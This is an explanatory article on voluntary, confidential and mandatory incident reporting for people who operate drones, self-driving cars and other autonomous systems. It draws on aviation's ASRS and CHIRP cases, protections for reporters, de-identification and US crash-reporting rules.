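# Incident and experience reporting for operators of autonomous systems

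## What experience reporting is and where it came from

Incident and experience reporting means asking the people who operate a machine to describe how it behaved, then passing their accounts to someone who can make it safer to use. The United States has run a national scheme for aviation since 1976, and railways, hospitals and fire services have since built their own. Drone pilots now report too, and people who supervise self-driving cars or hand tasks to AI agents (programs that carry out many steps unattended) are in a similar position.

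In September 2025 a commercial drone pilot in the United States set a DJI M30T, a small multi-rotor craft, to map 7.2 acres by itself from 185 feet. The drone took off, hovered at about ten feet and then shot upward. The pilot noticed that the rotor noise was not fading as it normally did, and the controller showed the drone passing its planned height. The pilot tried the return-to-home function, got no response, told a second person to watch the sky for aircraft, and switched to manual control. By then the drone had climbed past 400 feet and begun its mapping run at 607. The pilot landed it in under four minutes, with no injuries or damage. NASA published the account, without names or places, in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026).

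The pilot was the *operator*, the person who directs, supervises or takes over from an autonomous system in use. Safety drivers in self-driving cars and users of AI agents are also operators. An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some period without a person commanding each one. An *incident* is an event that caused harm or could have. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. On its drone flight report form, UC San Diego attributes the lack of harm to "a fortunate break in the chain of events". The M30T's climb was a near miss, and two other drone pilots in NASA's collection encountered low-flying helicopters.

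An *experience report* is an operator's account of how the system behaved, whether or not anything went wrong. The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reprints a letter in which a British airline pilot begins by saying there is no incident to report. The pilot then describes colleagues who wear a headset over one ear, listen to the cockpit with the other, and keep having to ask each other to repeat things.

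A large part of the case for collecting such accounts is that problems are common even though harm is rare. During trials at two test ranges in summer 2019, NASA gathered 116 reports of "off-nominal" situations (departures from the expected course) from 352 small-drone operations.

### What an operator can add to a log

The M30T's log, if anyone retrieved it, would show the climb far more exactly than the pilot could describe it, and might well include a target height. But only the pilot can say which height they meant to set, and without that nobody can tell whether the pilot entered the wrong height or the drone malfunctioned. The pilot also mentioned a firmware update the evening before, which an investigator would want to know early.

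Operators also see things outside the sensors' view. One pilot in the same collection landed a drone because a helicopter had come into sight. Unless the drone carried a receiver for aircraft signals, its log would show an ordinary landing.

Reports can also explain why a person did or did not intervene. CHIRP, the British counterpart of the American scheme, published the account of a drone pilot whose batteries ran down to 20 percent. The pilot did not know that the drone would begin to descend by itself at that level. The pilot pressed return-to-home, but the drone continued down into a tree about 1,700 feet from its launch point. Without the pilot's account, this might look like a slow reaction. CHIRP's board attributed the pilot's lack of knowledge to training and pre-flight checks, though a designer could reasonably read the same account as a case for a clearer warning.

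None of this makes an account true. NASA warns users of its collection that it does not investigate what reporters write, and that the number of reports on a problem cannot show how common the problem is. It says the reports are valuable for their narratives, which explain what happened and why. Charles Billings, who helped design the American scheme, held the same view. The scheme's director, Hooey (2021), quotes him in her slides, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, and contrasts his "careful study of the narratives submitted" with counting events.

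### The approach to Dulles

The American scheme grew out of a crash that another crew had narrowly avoided six weeks earlier. In January 1974 United Airlines started a programme that let its pilots report incidents to the company anonymously, and promised not to punish them for what they reported. That October a United crew was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, when a controller cleared them for an unexpected approach to runway 12. The chart's side view showed 1,800 feet at a point six nautical miles out, and the captain took the clearance as permission to descend to that height at once. He overlooked a higher minimum that applied over the hills further from the airport. The crew landed safely, then checked the chart again and realised that they had been at 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out.

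They reported it, and United looked into it. The most detailed account is in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. United's representative contacted the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out, and would watch flights on radar when other duties allowed. The company also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. United decided that it did not need to recommend anything to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sent its crews a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them "on their own".

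On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, diverted to Dulles because of high crosswinds at Washington National. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 nautical miles from the airport and gave no altitude limit. The captain announced 1,800 feet as "the bottom" and the first officer started down. A few minutes later the captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one of the routes in. He discussed it with the crew and concluded that the clearance allowed the descent. The aircraft hit the slope of Mount Weather, in Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard. Roughly half an hour earlier, another airline's captain had received a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum altitude, and landed safely using a different procedure.

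The October warning went a little further than United, though retellings often say it stayed inside the airline. The tower knew, and Linda Connell, a former director of the American scheme, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". The NTSB found that both the US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach". The FAA had also cautioned its controllers about a related misunderstanding in December 1970, in a notice that it cancelled the following June.

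So several organisations held parts of the warning, and one crew had fully described how they came to make the mistake. NASA's CALLBACK article *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) points out that there was no accepted way to pass that account to pilots at other airlines. United's own check may have made things worse, because the way pilots read a chart at leisure is a poor guide to what a crew will do in cloud with a clearance they did not expect. Witnesses also told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions because they were afraid of punishment.

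### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA opened its own voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. According to Connell, it had received no reports after six months, and the pilots' union told the FAA that reports could not go to the regulator. The FAA turned to NASA, which had researchers in human performance and no power to discipline anyone. The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) announced the change, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating on 15 April 1976.

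*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first three months. More than 99 percent of the usable ones identified the reporter. The comparison with the FAA's figure of zero reports is loose, because that figure rests on a recollection published decades later and the aviation industry helped promote the new scheme. Still, people who feared punishment were now signing their names. The staff sent 130 alert bulletins, short warnings with the identifying details removed, to the FAA and others able to fix the hazards. Of the 108 replies, 70 described action planned, under way or complete. Billings and colleagues already listed automation among the problems they meant to study.

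Four principles have governed the scheme since. Hooey defines them as follows.

- *Voluntary*: aviation personnel choose to send reports, so that the system can raise alerts and learn.
- *Confidential*: NASA protects identities by removing the names of people and companies and any other identifying detail.
- *Non-punitive*: the FAA will not use a qualifying report for disciplinary action, and NASA will not supply one for that purpose.
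- *Independent*: NASA stands apart from the reporter's employer and from the regulator.

"Qualifying" matters in the third of these, because accidents and crimes fall outside the protection.

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alert messages, and it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA CALLBACK, 2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. The monthly table has no separate line for drone operators, although ASRS has a form and a newsletter for them.

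Even the drone reports are only partly about machines acting on their own. Drone operators wrote 32 of the 50 reports in NASA's January 2026 collection, and pilots of crewed aircraft wrote the rest. In eight of the 32, the drone climbed, fell, flew erratically or flew off without a command from its pilot, or lost its radio link. Most of the other drone reports concern flights without the right permission. NASA chose the reports for relevance rather than at random, so the proportions are weak evidence about drone flying in general. They do suggest that the aviation record, though large, still contains little about autonomous behaviour.

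### Confidential, anonymous and mandatory reports

In *confidential* reporting, the people running the scheme know who the reporter is, at least for a time, and tell nobody else. This lets an analyst call the reporter with questions. One pilot in the NASA collection was helping a police patrol search for a missing child when the drone stopped obeying commands and fell from about 130 feet with its motors still running. The written report describes a sudden failure, but when the analyst called, the pilot added that the drone had responded late to commands once before. Because the scheme holds their names for a while, reporters have to trust the people running it. Investigators at CIRAS, the confidential scheme for British railways, protect reporters' identities by never calling their workplaces and by returning the original form without keeping a copy.

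*Anonymous* reporting removes that worry, because nobody knows who wrote a report, not even the people who run the scheme. Contributors may feel safer, but *Motivations for Incident Reporting* explains that investigators then have great difficulty establishing whether the event happened as described, and that spurious reports become a danger. Investigators also cannot simply ask around in a workgroup, since their questions might expose the author.

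In practice, the terms "confidential" and "anonymous" get mixed up. NASA promises drone operators "complete reporter anonymity" on its *UAS Form*, but a few lines further down it asks for a name, an address and telephone numbers. ASRS reports are confidential when they arrive and become anonymous once NASA has returned the identity strip and deleted those details.

A *mandatory report* is required by a law or regulator. Mandatory reporting gives good coverage because it doesn't depend on people choosing to report, but a rule can only demand the kinds of event its drafters thought of, and people under compulsion have little reason to volunteer more. For example, a train driver told CIRAS that when signallers asked him to test how slippery the rails were, he braked from a reduced speed, so the test would give no true idea of braking at normal speed. It is hard to imagine a rule that would have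 required him to report this. Voluntary reports work alongside mandatory ones. The FAA said in 1976 that its voluntary programme left every existing reporting duty in place, and *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes voluntary reports as filling gaps that mandatory ones leave.

### Supervising a machine and controlling it by hand

A person flying by hand knows what they commanded and can compare it with what the aircraft did. If it climbs when they did not ask it to, they know both things a useful report needs. A supervisor sets a goal or a plan and the machine picks the actions, so the supervisor's report has to start from what they expected the machine to do. That report can only be as good as their understanding of the machine at that moment.

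The person reporting an incident may understand little about what happened. In a two-sentence report in the NASA collection, a hobbyist wrote that the drone climbed from 390 to 625 feet while changing between manual and automatic modes, and that the pilot forced it back into manual and descended. The hobbyist didn't explain the climb and may have had no way to find out why it happened. NASA's record does include the control mode, with "transitioning between modes" as one of the entries.

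In another case, the pilot had no way of knowing the decisive facts. CHIRP summarised an investigation into a drone that struck the wall of a house while landing itself on a low battery. One of its two batteries had disconnected shortly after take-off, which restricted its top speed. The manual did not mention the restriction, and neither the pilot nor the company operating the drone knew of it. When the wind exceeded the manufacturer's limit, the controller displayed "Fly with caution, strong wind" but did not instruct the pilot to land. At best, the pilot could have reported that the drone flew slowly and that the controller gave a mild warning about the wind. Such a report would be good evidence of what the display led the pilot to believe, but would reveal little about why the drone behaved as it did.

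Supervisors may also be looking elsewhere, or may check a reliable machine less than they should, which researchers call automation complacency. *CHIRP Drone/UAS FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026), a notice from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, lists a drone report titled "I forgot my Drone was in the sky".

Something similar had already happened to airline pilots in 1974, with human controllers in place of the machine. The NTSB described how radar had gradually moved decisions about heading, altitude and speed from the cockpit to the ground. As pilots came to depend on controllers, they became less aware of the terrain below them. The parallel is only partial, because a pilot can ask a controller what a clearance means, as did the captain who landed half an hour ahead of Flight 514.

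## Choosing who runs the scheme and how reporters are protected

An operator who reports a problem may be admitting a mistake to someone who can dismiss or fine them. The organisations with that power are often the ones that can repair the machine or rewrite the procedure, so anyone setting up a scheme has to give up some ability to fix problems in order to reduce the risk of punishment for reporters.

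A crash in Wales shows that the knowledge needed to explain an accident, and the means to prevent another, can be spread across several organisations. In March 2025 a company flew a Velos V3, an uncrewed helicopter, for the first time with a new transponder, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's position. The helicopter changed flight mode without a command, dropped to the ground and burned. The official investigation, reprinted in CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026), drew on information from three organisations. The operating company knew that it had struggled with the radio links that day. The manufacturer deliberately cut the radio connection in a test and found that the controls held their last values. In the crash they had kept changing, so the investigators thought interference from the transponder was more likely than a lost signal. The CAA had the approval file, which showed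 that nobody there had assessed the transponder before authorising the flights. Afterwards the company switched from a 250-watt transponder to a 20-watt one, and the CAA began rewriting its approval template.

### Employer, manufacturer, regulator or third party

An employer knows most about the working day because it has the rota, the training records and the maintenance history, and it can change a procedure by the next morning. But the managers who read the reports may also decide on promotions and dismissals. In *Accident and near-miss reporting*, an article from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, CHIRP's maritime director Jeff Parfitt gives another reason for doubt: companies "don't want to declare near misses – or even actual incidents". Employers may also not share what they learn. Almost all the oil and gas companies working off the American coast had internal safety reporting,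 according to MarineLink's *Maritime Accidents & Confidential near-miss Reporting*, but legal and commercial worries kept them from sharing the data widely.

A manufacturer can compare reports from all its customers, read the logs against the design documents and change the software. If the pilot whose drone hit a house had told the manufacturer that the drone was flying slowly, an engineer there might have recognised the disconnected battery at once. But a manufacturer has commercial and legal reasons to find the operator at fault, and the operator cannot see what it does with a report. This conflict of interest matters for self-driving cars because the company that writes the driving software often employs the supervisor or pays the firm that does. Manufacturers run none of the schemes described below, so these advantages and drawbacks are based on reasoning rather than experience.

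A regulator hears from many companies and can force all of them to change. It can also take away a pilot's livelihood, which is why the FAA's programme received no reports in 1975.

An independent third party has no say over anyone's job or licence. It can also take reports from people a company's scheme doesn't cover. One report to CHIRP came from a cyclist whose helmet had been hit and damaged by a drone filming its owner on a walk. Another, in CHIRP's *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels*, came from aboard a large ship that met two small uncrewed vessels in the North Atlantic. The ship's radar detected both from seven nautical miles away, but the crew found them hard to see even in mild seas. But a third party can't repair anything itself and has to persuade someone else to, often without access to the logs.

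### How NASA and CHIRP keep their distance

The FAA pays most of the cost of ASRS, and NASA runs it. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the scheme's analysts, researchers and managers from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. The scheme's staff include retired controllers and mechanics, as well as active and retired pilots, so they can understand technical reports.

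CHIRP has been a charitable company since 1996, governed by a board of trustees. CHIRP's *What we do* describes a small, part-time central team, with contractors handling much of the detail on individual reports. The Charity Commission's *The CHIRP Charitable Trust* lists its income in the year to March 2024 as £587,238, which has to cover both aircraft and ships. The CAA funds the aviation side, while the maritime side has several funders, including Lloyd's Register Foundation and a seafarers' charity. CHIRP says that donors take no part in its strategic or operational decisions. That keeps the CAA away from the reports, but a scheme with one main funder could still lose its budget by annoying that funder, and ASRS faces the same risk.

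NASA returns a reporter's name early and then cannot contact the reporter again. CHIRP keeps the name until the reporter has seen the outcome and the case is closed, then deletes the personal data. Holding the name for longer lets CHIRP pursue an individual case with the company concerned, which it does only if the reporter consents. One member of CHIRP's staff knows who wrote the report, agrees with the reporter how to follow it up, and removes the identifying details before a board of volunteer specialists sees it.

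Because the drone industry is young, it may be hard to find a programme manager who knows drones well and has no stake in them. ARPAS-UK, the trade body for British drone operators, lists CHIRP's drone programme manager as one of its directors and as the managing director of a drone company. NASA's employment rule might well forbid that. Nothing suggests that the arrangement has harmed a reporter, but a pilot at a rival firm could hesitate to submit a report.

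### Company, union and regulator at one table

Many American airlines use a fourth arrangement, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which the parties a pilot might fear review reports together and commit in advance to rules for handling them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes an event review committee made up of a company manager, a representative of the employees or their union, and an FAA inspector. The committee investigates each report, decides whether to accept it and agrees what should happen next. All three members must find the decision acceptable, even if they would have preferred another. If they cannot agree on a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it.

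Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who sent it. The committee may require retraining or counselling, and an employee who doesn't complete it loses the protection. The company may not use the report for discipline either, unless it involves crime, alcohol, controlled substances, substance abuse or deliberate falsehood, which the FAA calls "the Big Five". The committee excludes those reports, along with reports of reckless or intentional violations, and it can exclude someone who repeats a failing that it has already tried to correct.

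Because the company sits on the committee, it can act on a particular mistake at a particular place. Jagnow's master's thesis, *Voluntary and Confidential Reporting Systems* (2007), reproduces an alert in which the UPS programme told crews at Vancouver not to taxi past a hold line without tower clearance. Small operators can join through an outside organiser such as the Air Charter Safety Foundation. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, so colleagues evidently report some of the same events. They have a reason to do so under the rules, because if a report implicates a colleague who has not written one, the committee may invite that person to report, and refers the possible violation to the FAA if they decline.

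The programme limits what the employee gets. The company can turn down a recommended fix, provided the programme's manager records the reason, and any party can leave the programme at any time.

The company can also still discipline someone using information it obtained independently of the report, and this limit would matter a great deal for autonomous systems. An airline may have little evidence of a missed radio call, but a robotaxi company has video and a log of every takeover, so it could usually find independent grounds for discipline if it looked. A promise not to use the report would therefore give a supervisor little protection. The company would have to promise not to discipline supervisors for the event itself, within stated limits, however it learned of it.

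### What ASRS promises

ASRS gives pilots both kinds of promise. A federal regulation backs up the FAA's undertaking not to use their reports against them, at least for breaches of the general flying rules. The FAA will also waive the penalty in some cases where it learns of a violation in another way, for instance from a controller. It may still investigate and record a violation, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

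1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold the certificate.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

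Under the third condition, a pilot who benefits from the waiver has a violation on record that rules out another waiver for five years, though they can still file as many reports as they like. The waiver covers only fines and suspensions. It does not protect the pilot from having their certificate revoked by the FAA or being dismissed by an employer for the same event.

The 10-day limit is awkward for people who supervise machines. A pilot flying by hand usually knows at once that they have climbed too high, but a remote pilot may not find out until they read the flight log two weeks later. The 10 days start when the pilot finds out or should have known, and an inspector could argue that the remote pilot should have known during the flight because the height was on the screen.

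### The identity strip

The identity strip is the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, address and telephone number. The FAA circular and *UAS Safety Reporting*, NASA's guide for drone operators, describe what happens to the strip.

When a report arrives, NASA's staff first check whether it describes a crime or an accident. They send crime reports to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. These reports get neither confidentiality nor the waiver, so NASA asks people not to send them. For any other report, NASA keeps the strip with the reporter's name while an analyst decides whether to telephone the reporter. It then stamps the strip with the date and mails it back without keeping a copy. NASA also makes the dates, times and places in the report less precise.

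An earlier version of the rules, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, said that NASA would normally remove identities within 72 hours if it needed nothing more from the reporter. The current version says only that this will happen in a timely manner.

Returning the strip instead of destroying it lets reporters prove that they wrote to NASA in time, without NASA keeping the list of names that reporters fear. The reporter holds the only proof and needs it only if the FAA opens a case. If they lose the strip, NASA cannot look them up.

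According to the FAA's 2021 circular, nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS since NASA took it over. That is a strong record over 45 years, although the FAA could not know if a colleague had recognised someone's story.

### Whether immunity shelters carelessness

A careless pilot can, to some extent, escape punishment by filing a report, which is an obvious objection to these protections. In a case archived by Justia, a pilot named Booher made an emergency landing after running out of fuel. The judge found that Booher had taken off with too little, which merited a 30-day suspension. The judge then waived the suspension because the violation was not deliberate and Booher had filed a report, though most people would call taking off without enough fuel careless.

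But Booher had also filled the aircraft with car petrol. The judge treated that as deliberate and imposed a 40-day suspension despite the report. Pilots can also lose the waiver when they didn't mean to break a rule. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's note, describes a pilot who lost it after the NTSB found the conduct neither deliberate nor inadvertent. The firm called the decision a blow to the programme.

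According to Rotor & Wing International, a federal appeals court's 1982 decision in *Ferguson v. NTSB* long set the meaning of "inadvertent". The court held that an inadvertent act is one that does not result from a purposeful choice. In the court's example, someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who places the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they didn't want it to fall.

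So under the waiver a pilot can avoid the penalty for a slip once in five years, but the FAA can still punish deliberate choices. The FAA gives up the penalty in cases like Booher's fuel shortage, and with it whatever deterrence a 30-day suspension provides. This loss is limited, because the FAA would never have heard about many of these events without the reports. In return it gets accounts of slips from people who would otherwise keep quiet. The court cases cannot show whether the waiver makes pilots less careful, but a pilot who runs out of fuel has stronger reasons than a suspension to avoid doing it again.

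The line between a slip and a choice is harder to draw for a supervisor. One drone pilot told CHIRP about filming a firework display, switching off the controller and chatting to a neighbour for about 15 minutes while the drone was still in the air. It seems to have clipped a parked car on its way down. The pilot chose to switch off the controller, but only because they had forgotten about the drone. A supervisor who looks at a phone because the car has driven perfectly for three hours has also made a choice, and might get no waiver under the *Ferguson* reading. Yet a safety team would very much want that supervisor's report. A scheme for autonomous systems would do better to list what it forgives, including lapses of attention during long uneventful supervision, than to borrow the word "inadvertent" and leave reporters to guess what it covers.

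### The FAA's order of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the FAA finalised an order protecting safety information that companies and other outside participants volunteer to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry that includes a Drone Safety Team. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the order covers material including safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether companies have carried out recommended improvements. The public will generally be unable to obtain this material under the Freedom of Information Act, and the protection can last indefinitely.

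The order excludes information about possible crimes, deliberate falsehood, reckless conduct and substance abuse. The FAA may also publish summaries or de-identified material to explain a rule change or pass on a safety finding.

This is protection from publicity, and it mainly helps organisations. A drone pilot who fears a suspension gains nothing from it and still needs ASRS, which the order leaves in place. Because aircraft manufacturers can take part, it could help with companies keeping what they know to themselves. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the proposal behind the order, described a shared registry where companies enter hazards that affect more than one of them. Each entry would be kept from the public until the team had validated the problem and approved it for release. The FAA reasonably argued that early entries may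 be incomplete or unreliable, but withholding them means outsiders cannot tell how long a known hazard has been in the registry or whether anyone has acted on it.

### Drones, uncrewed ships and the Army's Shadow

In April 2021 the FAA's revised circular named uncrewed aircraft among the operations that ASRS covers. Hobbyists, commercial pilots, public agencies, delivery companies and bystanders can all send reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* offers operators the same waiver of FAA penalties on the same four conditions. The waiver probably matters less to a hobbyist than to an airline captain, who has a certificate to lose.

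CHIRP has had a drone programme manager since September 2020. By June 2026 its numbered drone reports had reached only 41, few for a national scheme, although each gets about a page of specialist comment. Its maritime programme takes reports from anywhere in the world, and IMarEST's article invites operators of autonomous vessels to use it if the incident has a human element. Someone has since reported a near miss in a busy port during an operation with uncrewed craft. According to CHIRP, traffic left two vessels too little room to manoeuvre safely.

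The idea of giving drone crews this kind of protection predates all of these programmes. Jagnow's 2007 thesis examined how the US Army could adapt ASRS and ASAP for crews of the Shadow 200 reconnaissance drone. The Army had about 190 of these drones and, in the 2006 fiscal year, recorded 59 accidents that each caused between $20,000 and $1 million of damage. An earlier analysis that Jagnow cites found procedural errors in 40 percent of the Shadow accidents it studied. Jagnow surveyed and interviewed Shadow operators and found that they misunderstood the Army's existing hazard report form, and that people who reported errors met with negative responses. It is also awkward for an army to run such a scheme, because it employs the crews, writes their rules and disciplines them.

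One of the accidents shows why a crew might want protection. After a Shadow was damaged, its operators followed procedure and sent a command to stop its engine, but the ground station's faulty antenna did not transmit it. When the same crew took control of a second Shadow from the same station, the station sent the delayed command and the second aircraft crashed as well. On paper, the crew had lost two aircraft in one mission. Their account of the delayed command would have been very useful to other crews, but removing their names from it would have given them little protection, because much of the Shadow community must have known who they were.

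### Three supervisors on one shift

That difficulty gets worse as fleets get smaller. Suppose a robotaxi company employs 24 remote supervisors in a city. Three work each evening, one per district, so each supervisor works every eighth evening, in a different district each time. A supervisor sends a confidential report about a car that tried to drive around a stationary fire engine. The report gives the date (Tuesday 28 April), the street and the software version. The scheme deletes the supervisor's name and publishes the rest.

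Anyone with the rota can now work backwards. The date leaves three people. The street gives the district, and so leaves one.

Even with the street removed and the date changed to "April", the software version can narrow down who was involved. All 24 people worked at least one evening that month, but suppose that only one district's cars had the new software, and only from 21 April. The event must then have happened on one of ten evenings in that district, which leaves ten possible people. That may be acceptable, but the editor has to work out the number to know. Privacy researchers call a record *k-anonymous* if at least *k* people fit its visible details. A scheme can choose a minimum, say five or ten, and check each report against the rota before publishing it.

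| Detail in the report | What to publish | What analysts lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 28 April, 9.40 pm | Spring, after dark | The link to weather, roadworks and the car's log |
| The street and junction | A two-lane street with parked cars | Whether several reports concern the same place |
| Exact software version | A recently updated version | Whether the fault began or ended with one release |
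| Seven years as a bus driver, then four months as a supervisor | Less than a year in the job | Whether earlier driving experience made a difference |
| The supervisor's exact words over the radio | A paraphrase | Whether a standard phrase caused confusion |

Even this may fail to hide the reporter from the employer, who has the cars' logs as well as the rota. If the logs show that only one car in April met a fire engine and needed a supervisor, the employer can identify the reporter from those details, however vague the date. ASRS reports can carry the same risk. When NASA published the account of the drone that climbed to 607 feet, it left in the area the pilot was mapping, 7.2 acres. The client who ordered the survey might recognise that figure, though it would be no use to a stranger. CHIRP removed the name of a gorge where another pilot had lost a drone, which works well when the drone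 is a popular model with many owners. No amount of redaction would stop the neighbour from recognising the firework pilot.

If an event is so unusual that its details could identify the reporter, the scheme can wait for several similar reports and publish the pattern they show, such as cars misjudging stationary emergency vehicles. This takes time, and in a small fleet a second report may never come. If the hazard is urgent, an analyst can ask the reporter, while the scheme still has their name, whether they accept the risk of being identified by a more detailed warning.

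Analysts also need the precise details, so they should finish any work that depends on them before deleting them. Asking the company for a log from the evening of 28 April reveals who the reporter is. Analysts could instead ask for the logs of every takeover in the city that month and find the right one themselves. The company may object to handing over so much data, so it would help to agree on the right to request it when setting up the scheme.

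## Deciding what operators should report and designing the form

Designers of a voluntary reporting scheme should find out what regulators already collect before they write any questions. American law requires self-driving car companies to report many of their crashes, and California also requires them to report some other events. Operators have limited patience for paperwork, and asking them to describe the same events again will use up some of it.

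### Crashes that companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, collects crash reports from named companies that make automated driving systems or run vehicles equipped with them. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025 and last until April 2028. The rules also cover crashes involving driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible, but only the more serious ones.

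A crash means any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A car that touches nothing can still count as involved if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision. The company has to report if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. The 30-second margin covers cases where the system shuts down just before the car hits something. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car struck a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

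Companies have two deadlines:

- *Five days after learning of the crash*, if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle involved hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or if an airbag went off. For self-driving vehicles, a crash that leaves any vehicle needing a tow also counts.
- *The 15th of the following month*, for other self-driving crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Cheaper damage counts too if the self-driving vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

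The order uses "operator" to mean the company running the vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the duty to report falls on companies, not individuals. But what individuals say can trigger it. A company has "notice" of a crash once it hears of one from any source, in writing or in speech, whether or not it has checked the facts. If a safety driver mentions a collision at the end of a shift, the company's reporting deadline therefore starts to run, and an alert message from a confidential scheme could have the same effect. The scheme should warn reporters about this, since a company with a legal duty to report a crash will look for the details.

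NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025. Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes or file a monthly return confirming that they had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that they will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. But without the return, a month with no reports could mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

The order doesn't require reports of dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. NHTSA can still investigate such driving, and in November 2026 it was examining whether a Waymo software fix had worked, because reports of the company's robotaxis passing stopped school buses had continued. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 2,900 cars were under scrutiny. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*,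 reports that NHTSA also found driverless vehicles driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and told developers to present solutions by the end of July. In both situations, the person supervising the car may know about the problem long before anyone gets hurt.

### What California adds for test vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, companies testing self-driving vehicles must send it:

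- *Crashes*: the full federal report, which California will go on requiring even if NHTSA withdraws its order.
- *Takeovers after a system failure*: every occasion on which a test driver took over because the system had failed, with the time, the place and a description of the cause that a non-technical person can follow.
- *Immobilisations*: driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane, including how long each was there, how someone moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks.
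- *Hard braking*: any braking by the system that takes at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) off the car's speed, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
- *Miles driven* in autonomous mode.

All of these except the crash reports start 120 days after the rules take effect, so the earliest they could start was late August 2026. A company must also report when it has had no events of a given kind, so that a missing report isn't mistaken for a month without events. Since July, police officers have been able to write a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. The new rules don't change robotaxi companies' separate duties to the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*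 (2026).

The company files all five kinds of report. The test driver, who must be its employee, contractor or designee, files none.

Suppose a safety driver is testing a car whose sensors and computers are all working. The car starts to pull out in front of a cyclist, and the driver grabs the wheel. The car hits nothing, so NHTSA gets no report. California used to require a report of any "disengagement", which included a test driver taking control because safety required it. The DMV has replaced disengagements with a narrower category, system failures, which the California State Assembly describes as malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably. A company could say that the car misjudged the gap but did not malfunction. The DMV's list of possible causes includes weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests a broader reading, but the company first decides what counts.

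Remote staff see even more events that nobody has to report. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, distinguishes remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, from remote assistants, who give a car information or a new goal and leave the driving to it. A stopped car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it. If a remote assistant gets it moving again by suggesting another route, the company probably doesn't have to report the stop, although the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways of moving a stuck car. None of these reports covers whether the assistant's screen showed the wrong thing or whether the cars had been sending the same odd question all week.

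Mandatory reports also make it harder to protect the identity of people who report confidentially. California requires the time of each takeover and its coordinates to four decimal places, which locates it to within about ten metres. Members of the public may be able to obtain redacted versions under the state's records law. If a safety driver describes the same takeover to a confidential scheme, the editor has to check that readers couldn't identify the driver by comparing the published account with those records or the rota.

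### Harm, surprise or an ordinary shift

Most existing schemes ask operators to report events that caused harm or nearly did. This keeps the reporting burden low, because such events are uncommon and operators don't need persuading that they matter. But operators have to recognise how close they came to harm, and they will leave out anything that seems merely annoying. Stuck robotaxis were an annoyance in San Francisco for years, and the California State Assembly notes that the DMV learned about them only from social media and the news. In 2023 the city's transport authority cited a series of emergency calls about cars obstructing traffic. It said these probably covered a fraction of the incidents, because most of the reported stops happened late at night and many people would not think of calling 911.

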